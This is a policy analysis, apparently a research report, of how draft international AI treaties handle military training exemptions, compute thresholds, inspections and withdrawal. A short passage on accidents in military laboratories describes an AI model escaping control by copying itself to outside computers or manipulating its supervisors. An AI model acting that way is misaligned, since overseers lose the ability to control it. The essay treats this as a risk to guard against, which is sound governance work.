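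The drafting history supports the AUKUS partners on the narrow legal point, since the negotiators deliberately left out a requirement for board approval. China has an obvious interest in the outcome, because the submarines would operate near its coast, and it runs its own nuclear submarines without agency inspections. But its argument has some merit, because the first arrangement will set a precedent for every later one, including one for a less trusted government, and Iran told the agency in 2018 that it had decided to develop naval reactors. The promise of "appropriate action" also leaves unclear whether the board could reject a text or only take note of it.

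A critic in InDepthNews goes further and disputes the agency's inference that, because the NPT forbids only explosives, countries may use safeguarded material for other military purposes. The inference does rest on the treaty's silence about such uses, but the model agreement expressly refers to a "non-proscribed military activity", so it is hard to argue that the drafters overlooked them.

### Withdrawing chips from monitoring

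Governments that had put their largest computing clusters under international monitoring could make a similar request. Suppose an air force wanted to run an approved model on some of the monitored chips for air defence. A ban on frontier training would allow this use, but the air force would not want foreign monitors on computers that track its aircraft. Under a clause modelled on paragraph 14, it could withdraw the chips from monitoring, report how many it had taken and promise not to use them for training.

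That promise would be harder to verify than one about submarine fuel. Removing fuel from a sealed reactor takes a shipyard and special equipment, while an engineer can switch chips from running a model to training one by changing the software. Inspectors can also measure nuclear material when it returns to civilian use and look for a shortfall. But the air force could use its chips for a year of forbidden training and return every one in working order, with no trace of how they had been used.

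A limit on how many chips a country may withdraw, and for how long, would be more useful than the promise. A thousand chips like El Capitan's, for example, would be far too few to match a frontier training run within a year. The limit would have to cover all of a country's agencies together, as the one-tonne ceiling for chemicals does. Otherwise, each service could withdraw its own share and they could combine the chips later.

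Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips before the military took them away. Scher explains that chips in a large training run usually have to exchange a lot of data, while separate groups can run a finished model with very little communication. Slow connections would therefore hinder training much more than air defence. He cautions that the method is at an early stage and may fail if developers get better at training across scattered sites. The air force could also replace the cables after the inspectors left, so inspectors would need to return periodically to check the wiring, but they wouldn't need to see what the model was doing.

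The treaty should fix these limits before anyone asks for a withdrawal. The IAEA's members left the details of paragraph 14 open in the early 1970s, when the question was mostly hypothetical. The agency is now working them out with governments that have already committed to building or buying submarines.

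## How draft AI treaties treat state projects

None of the main proposals for an AI treaty has an equivalent of paragraph 14, which lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for military use. The proposals rarely mention armed forces. The two most detailed drafts ban both governments and companies from training large models, but states could still gain a military exemption through the drafts' rules on exceptions, amendments and withdrawal.

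### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy and colleagues' plan for an international consortium, MAGIC, would make "any advanced AI development outside of MAGIC illegal". Read literally, this ban would cover military projects too.

The proposal never applies this rule to an army, however. It mentions the military only when it cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that MAGIC could protect its secrets. The American military hid the nature of that project from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The same example gives reason to worry that a military could hide an AI project, which would need far fewer people.

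Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two compute thresholds for training runs. Developers whose runs reached the lower one would face audits and reporting requirements in the country where they worked, so a defence ministry working between the two thresholds would answer to its own government. Runs that reached the higher one would be "prohibited by default". That phrase implies that exceptions are possible, but the proposal does not give anyone the power to grant them.

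The proposal leaves the legislation to others, but Hausenloy and colleagues expected the United States and a few other countries to pass national moratoriums first, which could then form the basis of a treaty. If those moratoriums applied only to companies, defence ministries could start their own programmes before treaty talks began and would then have an interest in protecting them during the negotiations.

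The hardware controls in the draft treaties might cover a ministry that runs its own computers. Member countries would track AI chips in a directory and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't join or broke the rules. But a country that already had enough chips, or made its own, could still supply its army.

The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) also proposes MAGIC, which it describes as "the world's only artificial general intelligence project". It presents the consortium as an alternative to a race between corporations. Thinking only of companies as competitors makes it easy to overlook the government's own laboratories.

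### The ban on states themselves

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes into much more legal detail. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

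Article IV is nearly the same in both drafts. Each party agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. The first promise covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies, because their conduct counts as the state's own. The second covers companies, including those working for a ministry. A later paragraph gives governments and companies the same freedom to train small models, with the words "Each Party, and entities within its jurisdiction".

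The limits work as follows:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach this level in a week.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run in advance and get approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times this amount.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of a finished model, including models that predate the agreement. An army could therefore adapt a company's old frontier model, but with no more than one five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

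The middle band might be the hardest for armed forces to accept. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training site, check that the training code uses only permitted techniques, and both approve the run in writing. The government must also give staff of the agreement's technical body supervised access to the training data. If the US Air Force wanted to spend 10²³ FLOP training a model on its radar recordings, it would need a Chinese inspector's written approval. Scher and colleagues apparently foresaw such cases, since they list classified data among the secrets that the access rules should protect. In the annotated draft, an international agency handles approvals, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

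Neither text exempts work done for protective purposes. Both presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The CIA defended its model germ bomb by pointing to its motive, but an agency that trained a forbidden AI model to study a rival's capabilities could not use that defence.

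The parties also promise not to conduct prohibited research, such as certain work on making training more efficient. Article IX requires each party to have a domestic agency that penalises "domestic researchers and organizations" for breaking the research rules. It does not specify whether those organisations include ministries. A legislature could therefore exempt its defence laboratories from the penalties and argue that it had complied with Article IX, though the state would still breach the treaty if the laboratories did the research.

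### Inspectors at military data centres

Both texts require governments to move every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. Neither text exempts military clusters. Each government must also submit a register of these clusters, with their locations and the number and type of chips, and update it every 90 days.

However, the MIRI agreement allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at military and other facilities that are sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, including of computers not used for AI. They insist that someone must still verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites. They also concede that different rules for these sites could seem unfair and make the agreement less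 viable.

If the technical body cannot be sure what a cluster is doing, the cluster's owner must switch it off. A ministry that relied on the cluster for air defence would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with the inspectors. But the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, including those about their own data centres.

The same problem affects challenge inspections. These need a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. The text does not stop a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so either country could keep inspectors away from a suspected military site. A state accused under the Chemical Weapons Convention has no such power. The annotated draft is stronger here because a majority of its 15-member council can order an inspection.

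Under the MIRI agreement, the two powers would also use their own intelligence services to monitor each other. If either found credible evidence of a forbidden project, it could take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres. Both drafts treat these actions as a last resort. They would be extremely dangerous between two nuclear powers, and removing the suspected country's veto over inspections would be safer.

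Covert state-backed projects could still defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might then have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### What armies could still do with existing AI

An army could keep using permitted models under either draft, even to select targets. The limits on training would prevent it from building a much better model, and monitors would check that its larger clusters were not training one.

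Limits on military use appear mainly in an appendix to the MIRI agreement, which describes how the United States and China might build up to a full treaty. In the first stage, they would promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids and healthcare networks. This would build on their 2024 understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Later, they would exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems. Scher and colleagues present these stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

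### Exceptions and amendments

Article IV of each draft lets officials authorise carve-outs from the limits for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A government could request one for a military project, but it would have to persuade the director-general that the project was safe.

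The two texts differ on who decides whether to grant a carve-out. In the MIRI agreement, the technical body grants them, and either the United States or China can veto them. China would presumably veto one for the Pentagon unless China received something similar. The annotated draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires a two-thirds vote of its council, which is made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members. If all 15 voted, a carve-out would need ten votes. No single country could block a carve-out for a military project, but it would need the support of many governments that gained nothing from the project.

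The amendment process is a bigger weakness in the MIRI agreement. Amendments take effect once every member of the Executive Council agrees, and other parties can only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore give themselves matching military exemptions while everyone else stayed bound. The result would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with two privileged states instead of five. In the annotated draft, any party can block an amendment to the main text by objecting.

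Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this much power because no agreement could work without them. That justifies giving them a veto over weakening the rules, but not the power to rewrite the rules without anyone else's consent. An amendment that created a military exemption could require the approval of all parties, or at least a large majority.

### Reservations, expiry and withdrawal

Neither draft forbids reservations, although the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids any to its articles. A government could therefore try to join on the condition that the limits did not apply to its armed forces. The other parties' silence would probably not be enough for this to succeed, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation to a treaty that sets up an international organisation needs the acceptance of that organisation's competent body. The annotated draft clearly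 sets one up, and the MIRI agreement arguably does too.

Finke uses "reservation" more loosely, to mean any way of modifying a treaty after it takes effect. Finke focuses mainly on how a limit on training should end, and recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A government that wanted its army to train larger models could refuse the extension. Finke warns that developers who are confident the agreement will expire could spend the months beforehand preparing. A defence ministry could do the same.

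Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up, the signatories could resume training in time to stay ahead. But the same period would suit a member that wanted to free its own military from the agreement, since it could start building a data centre the day it gave notice. Finke would omit the clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

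In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, to pursue technology that the treaty prohibited. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered the government's efforts to protect Americans against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. A later president could make nearly the same case for a military AI system. An AI treaty could make withdrawal harder by adopting a rule from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a party involved in an armed conflict when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over.

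MIRI's text and the annotated draft both require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. The departing state must also send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the remaining parties approve, or make them permanently unusable. A government therefore could not leave the treaty and then lawfully start a large military training run with its existing chips, though one prepared to abandon the treaty might well keep them anyway. Scher and colleagues admit that penalties did not stop North Korea after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

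One stronger option that has been suggested is for American and Chinese officials to install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. The operator of a civilian data centre might accept this if compensated, but an air force would be very reluctant to let a rival turn off its planning systems in a war. Governments would therefore probably demand exceptions for military clusters first.

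### A multinational project without a ban

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) proposes joint development on very different terms. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and computing power but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. They would pool their chips, researchers and data to train frontier models together.

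The blueprint does not ban training by anyone else, so its members could keep their national and defence programmes. It lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits of joining. It also argues that countries should not base defence planning on foreign models, because a supplier can withdraw access or forbid military use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military applications.

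Cost would discourage separate national programmes more than any rule would. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. A defence ministry in a middle-sized country would therefore have good reason to use the shared model.

How freely it could do so would depend on whether the founding members chose to license the models to each country, have a central body run them, or release them openly. The blueprint leaves that decision to them. If a licence came with a copy of the model, each ministry could adapt it in private. A central operator could at least see how ministries used the model and refuse some requests. The choice would matter even more if governments later turned the partnership into a development monopoly, because any copies ministries already held would be hard to recover.

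### The consortium as an exception to the ban

Even without a military exemption, MAGIC would be an exception to the ban. Critics object that a system too dangerous for a company or an army to build is just as dangerous in an international laboratory. If nobody knows how to control such a system, it could escape from any of the three.

The objection also makes it hard to choose a threshold. Governments will ask why their own important projects have to stop at the threshold if training just above it is safe, and the consortium should stop there too if nobody can be sure that such training is safe. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group.

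Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the consortium would work differently from today's companies. It would begin with models about as capable as the largest of 2023, such as GPT-4, and try to redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. It would move slowly to more capable models only after proving a design safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would do this work on isolated computers at a highly secure site.

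*Taking control* adds that a worldwide limit on everyone else's training would let the consortium do this research without racing anybody. This is the best part of the reply, because a company that pauses to test its model may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a monopoly does not face that risk.

The promise to prove safety is less convincing. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports safer designs. Finke notes that many people working on AI consider provably safe systems unattainable. If those people are right, a consortium that kept its promise would never build anything beyond its starting point, and member governments might grow impatient and press it to lower its standards. A consortium founded now would also face pressure to start from models far more capable than GPT-4.

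Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that the safety research itself could be dangerous. If a method that let small models do the work of large ones leaked, it could make today's largest models much more powerful. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries. A defence ministry that wanted those methods for its own models would have a motive to get around the vetting.

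Weapons laboratories already have much of the proposed security, including isolated networks, background checks and guarded buildings, so a defence ministry could claim that its own site was just as safe as the consortium's. The better arguments for the consortium are that several governments would oversee it and that it would have no rival, neither of which would be true of a national military project.

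Scher and colleagues initially avoid the difficulty by exempting no developer. They mention an internationally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, together with several years of success in aligning AI with its developers' goals. This answers the objection better than MAGIC does, but governments would have to go without more capable AI for longer, possibly for decades. Defence ministries would probably press for exemptions throughout that time.

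The table compares the five proposals. Finke's assumes a limit on training similar to the one in the MIRI agreement.

| Text | Does it bind the state? | Military exception | Who may grant exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Apparently, but it leaves the legal rules to others | None mentioned | Not specified |
| The MIRI agreement | Yes | None, but lighter inspection of sensitive sites | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
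| Annotated draft, by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Yes | None, but inspection varies with sensitivity | Two-thirds of a 15-member council |
| Blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues | No, because it contains no ban | None needed | Not applicable |
| Recommendations by Finke | Yes, by assumption | None mentioned | The parties together can relax the limit, and each can withdraw |

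## What a military exemption would do to an international monopoly

A military exemption could damage an international development monopoly even if it covered only a few classified programmes and perhaps 1% of a country's chips. The damage would depend on how much of the banned work could move into those programmes.

### Companies, chips and researchers

A frontier laboratory facing closure under a ban would have a strong reason to seek a defence contract. The contract would let it keep its engineers and computing clusters, and if the ban lapsed, the laboratory would be years ahead of competitors that had stopped.

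The Pentagon already plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure, accredited data centres, according to *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, daily.dev's summary of a March 2026 MIT Technology Review story. Adapting a model takes far less computing than a frontier training run, but the plan would give companies approved sites and security-cleared staff that they could later use for one.

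A government could also compel companies to work for it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might bring artificial general intelligence development under direct government control. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of essential supplies. Read literally, the act might let a president reserve so much computing power for a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If a treaty exempted military work, a president could use the same powers to bring the country's leading laboratories under the exemption.

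Under most proposed bans, companies could still use their chips to run existing models, but an agency allowed to train new models would probably outbid them for the best clusters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported in May that the White House had approved a secret request for money to buy advanced chips. At 2025 prices, $9 billion would pay for roughly 290,000 Nvidia H100s. The agencies wanted the chips to make full use of the latest models, but a large cluster of such chips can usually train new models too.

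Researchers are scarcer than chips. In a post on whether states would cheat, MIRI guessed that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that criminalizing the work would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

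Both guesses assume that these researchers cannot legally continue their work anywhere. A military exemption would leave them one employer, which could offer good pay and a patriotic reason to carry on. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, inspectors could interview former frontier researchers and track where they work. The inspectors might learn that 50 researchers had joined a defence ministry, but they could not object if the ministry's programme was exempt.

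### What 1% of a country's chips could train

Suppose a country has a million AI chips and exempts 1% of them for defence. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of an H100 at a precision common in training, and achieves 40% of that on average. The 10,000 exempt chips together perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Dividing the size of a training run by this speed gives the time it would take:

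| Size of training run | With 1% of the chips | With 10% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 4 years | 4.8 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The exempt chips would pass the strictest ceiling in three days but would need almost eight years to reach the loosest. An exemption of 1% is therefore enough to break a strict ban quickly, but not to match the largest known training run soon enough to be useful.

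The calculation assumes that the agency has all the chips at one site with fast connections and uses them for nothing else. The 40% figure also has to allow for breakdowns. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same failure rate, 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours. Engineers can manage that, but nobody would plan a four-year run, because many of the chips would fail or become obsolete before it finished. An agency would more likely ask for a larger exemption.

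A larger model takes proportionately longer to train. A run using five times as much computing as Grok 4 would take 20 years on the exempt chips. But an effective ban would stop everyone else from training larger models, so the agency would not need to train ever larger ones to keep up.

Better algorithms would help the agency. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after five years the agency could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in about 45 days instead of four years. It could also use the exempt chips to help find those algorithms. Scher cites research on two leading models which found that their developers had tested about half of the underlying innovations on fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent. The agency could run more than a thousand experiments of that size at once.

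Some forecasters are less worried about a small covert project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a joint American and Chinese system of control. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5% and used them to train dangerous military AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

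That estimate concerns hidden chips. Unlike a hidden programme, an exempt one could buy replacements for broken chips, recruit openly and draw power from the grid without arousing suspicion. It could also add its legal chips to any that the country had hidden.

### Classified sites and the inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any computing capacity large enough to break it. They examine how inspectors could find capacity outside that control. A military exemption would deliberately place some capacity outside the agreement's control, and better detection would not bring it back.

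Finding secret sites is already the hardest part of the problem. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellite images usually reveal a data centre's cooling equipment if the site draws at least 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 H100s. A computer program that searched such images found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it.

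A government that tried to hide a site would have better chances. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring in total. Teague and colleagues also examined seabed data centres. They concluded that a state would more likely choose an underground site or disguise one as an ordinary industrial building, because a large training run needs constant repairs that are very hard to do underwater.

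With an exemption, the state would not need to hide its site. Satellite images could show the cooling towers of a lawful military data centre, but not whether its computers were planning fuel deliveries or training a frontier model. The agency running it could also install more chips than it was allowed, and the extra power use might not look unusual.

Governments have made a similar exception before. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their testing underground and carried out most of their tests after signing the treaty.

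Inspectors would have to rely more on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and determined states could probably get around these until research advances substantially. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Governments could start using these with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

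Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising methods against covert projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, supports the emphasis on human sources by arguing that AI will fill electronic intelligence with noise and disinformation.

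An exemption would make whistleblowers much less useful. A scientist who revealed an exempt training run would expose a lawful secret, and could go to prison without showing that anyone broke the treaty. Foreign spies might still discover the run, but their governments would have no legal grounds to demand that it stop. A precise limit on the exempt work would help, because a scientist could then report an agency for exceeding it.

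Scher also proposes international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge the host country had accepted. These could cover a military site if the treaty gave the judge that power. Countries have opened very sensitive sites to foreigners before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the 1991 START I treaty on nuclear arms led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

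Such access can take a long time to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Arms control agreements at that time relied on satellites, spy planes, seismographs and intelligence. Those methods worked reasonably well for missile silos, but a photograph of a data centre shows much less about what the computers inside are doing.

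### How rivals would respond

Other governments would have to guess how large an exempt programme was. Suppose the country in the example declared 10,000 military chips, and a rival feared it had hidden another 500,000, the top of MIRI's range for the whole world. The country would need four years to match the Grok 4 run with the declared chips alone, but only four weeks with the hidden chips as well. A cautious defence ministry would plan for something closer to four weeks, even if the hidden chips did not exist.

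The rival would have an exemption too and would probably use it, which would give both countries a reason to exempt more chips. Smaller treaty members might conclude that they had given up frontier AI while the great powers continued in secret. The international body would then face competition, and its members might press it to keep up with their own militaries or might stop sending it their best researchers.

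In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. That could help inspectors identify an army's systems, but it would not show how powerful a model the army was training.

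Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, whether or not they are right. A government that feared a rival was building a decisive AI weapon might attack first to prevent it. An exemption would make such fears harder to dispel, because the exempt state could not prove its restraint without letting others inspect the programme it wanted to keep secret.

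Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the long, uncertain period before general AI arrives could be the most unstable, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Even if she is right, secret military exemptions would be a poor compromise, because they would prolong the uncertainty without making the race more transparent.

### Accidents in a military laboratory

An AI system that escapes human control is dangerous whoever built it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that serious risks could arise during training or internal use, before a model reaches any customer. The model might copy itself to outside computers or manipulate its supervisors, or someone might steal it. A rule that allowed an army to train a model as long as it didn't release it would prevent none of this.

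Armed forces have some advantages over companies, such as long experience of guarding secrets and no commercial deadlines. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to protect their models from theft by determined states. If theft is the main worry, a military laboratory could well be safer than a private one.

But secrecy makes other mistakes harder to catch. Outside researchers cannot test a classified model, and a junior engineer may hesitate to challenge a project that senior officers consider vital. Rivalry can also replace commercial deadlines with military ones. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that competition pushes both companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

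Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several safeguards for a government project. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause and dispute safety decisions anonymously through a protected channel. These are sensible conditions for any exemption, but one government would still decide how much risk to impose on everyone else.

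### The case for an exemption

The most obvious argument for a military exemption is that a country outside the treaty could train a powerful system for cyberattacks, and members might need something comparable to defend themselves. Members could reply that it is safer to deny the outsider chips than to race it. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that ASML makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they use. A coalition that controlled these suppliers could stop most outsiders from building a large cluster.

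That reply works much better against a small country than against China or the United States. Either would already have plenty of chips if it stayed out of the treaty, and China is also developing its own suppliers. Better algorithms could eventually let a smaller country do dangerous work with the chips it has. A member might then reasonably want a way to respond, though others could monitor a right to suspend the treaty openly more easily than a permanent secret exemption.

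Military officials could also argue that they need to test hostile systems. Running a captured or copied model does not require training a new one, so a treaty could allow testing and still forbid training. If nobody could obtain the hostile model, an agency would want to build an imitation, as the CIA did with a Soviet germ bomb. Testing with existing models would be safer, but they would be a poor substitute if a covert project had spent ten years getting ahead of them.

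The need to protect secrets is a better reason to limit what inspectors see than to let an agency train whatever it likes, since monitoring devices could check that the agency stays under a compute ceiling without exposing its data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could, with serious effort, verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. It describes worse prospects for verifying detailed rules on mobile AI in weapons, but a ban on frontier training would not need such rules.

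Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies are untested or do not exist yet, so during those few years inspectors might need more physical access than an army would tolerate. Even perfect data privacy would not hide the site's location, which an enemy could use to plan an attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, offer the broadest objection to keeping armies out of AI development. They argue that governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and that "attempts to exclude government involvement cannot change this reality". They expect states to restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect rivals to hack its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres.

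Under a treaty without a military exemption, governments would still run the international body and enforce the ban. Hendrycks and colleagues give them a reason to accept such a treaty when they write that one state's loss of control over its AI would endanger every other state. If the fear of sabotage can restrain a government, a treaty backed by the same fear might do so with less risk of war. Their system of deterrence by sabotage also depends on states being able to see into one another's data centres, which a secret military exemption would prevent.

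*Superintelligence Strategy* aims to deter bids for dominance, but it also recommends that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and strengthen their own chip industries. A government that agreed with it could support a ban on superintelligence and still insist on training frontier models below that level for ordinary military uses. It would then have to persuade its rivals that it knew where superintelligence began.

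### Comparing the remedies

Negotiators have several ways to limit the damage. They differ in how much military training they allow and in what inspectors would have to establish:

| Remedy | What armed forces may train | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Only the small models open to everyone | That no site runs a large training job |
| Capped and declared defence facility | Models up to a fixed limit | That the facility stays below its limit, and that no others exist |
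| Defensive research by the international body | Only the small models open to everyone | That no national site runs a large training job |
| Exceptions by vote | Whatever each decision permits | That the work matches the decision |
| Contractors bound without exception | Anything, using government staff and computers | Who did the work |

A ban with no exemption is the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to judge an agency's motives. It also gives researchers and whistleblowers a clear rule. It would not stop a determined state from cheating, and inspectors would still need some access to military data centres. Its biggest drawback is that the countries with the most chips might refuse to join, and a strict treaty would achieve little without them.

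Giving defensive research to the international body would answer some of the military's concerns without letting national programmes continue. MIRI discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert programme might have, to estimate how far such a programme could have got. MIRI's researcher sometimes sees the idea as similar to ordinary security testing, and sometimes as chasing "a ghost off of a cliff". The project could create the system the treaty was meant to prevent, and its results would help any member that was secretly cheating. A sensible rule would be to start with existing models and begin a shadow project only on good evidence of a covert one.

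A capped defence facility, modelled on the one allowed for chemical weapons, would be a tolerable concession if the cap were low enough. About 80 of the chips in the earlier example could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a facility with 80 chips could not exceed the strictest ceiling within a year. It would have less than a hundredth of the 10,000 chips in the 1% exemption. Members would still have to count earlier training towards the cap and lower the cap over time. An army might find such a small facility useful for testing defences, but it would probably ask for a bigger one.

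Voting on exceptions would be more flexible, because members could approve one project for a fixed period instead of exempting a whole agency. The military would have to explain the project to other governments, which would discourage many applications. Two powerful states could still agree to vote for each other's programmes. The rules could reduce this risk by requiring approval from a large majority of the members without a frontier programme. Every exception should also have a compute limit in FLOP and an expiry date, so that continuing the work would require another vote.

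Binding contractors without exception would close the quickest route around a ban, because private companies have most of the people and equipment. But a ministry could still buy the chips and hire the researchers itself, and it might not need to hire them full time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time reserve officers. To make the rule effective, drafters would have to apply the ban to the ministry too, and forbid companies to lend staff or hand over models for banned training.
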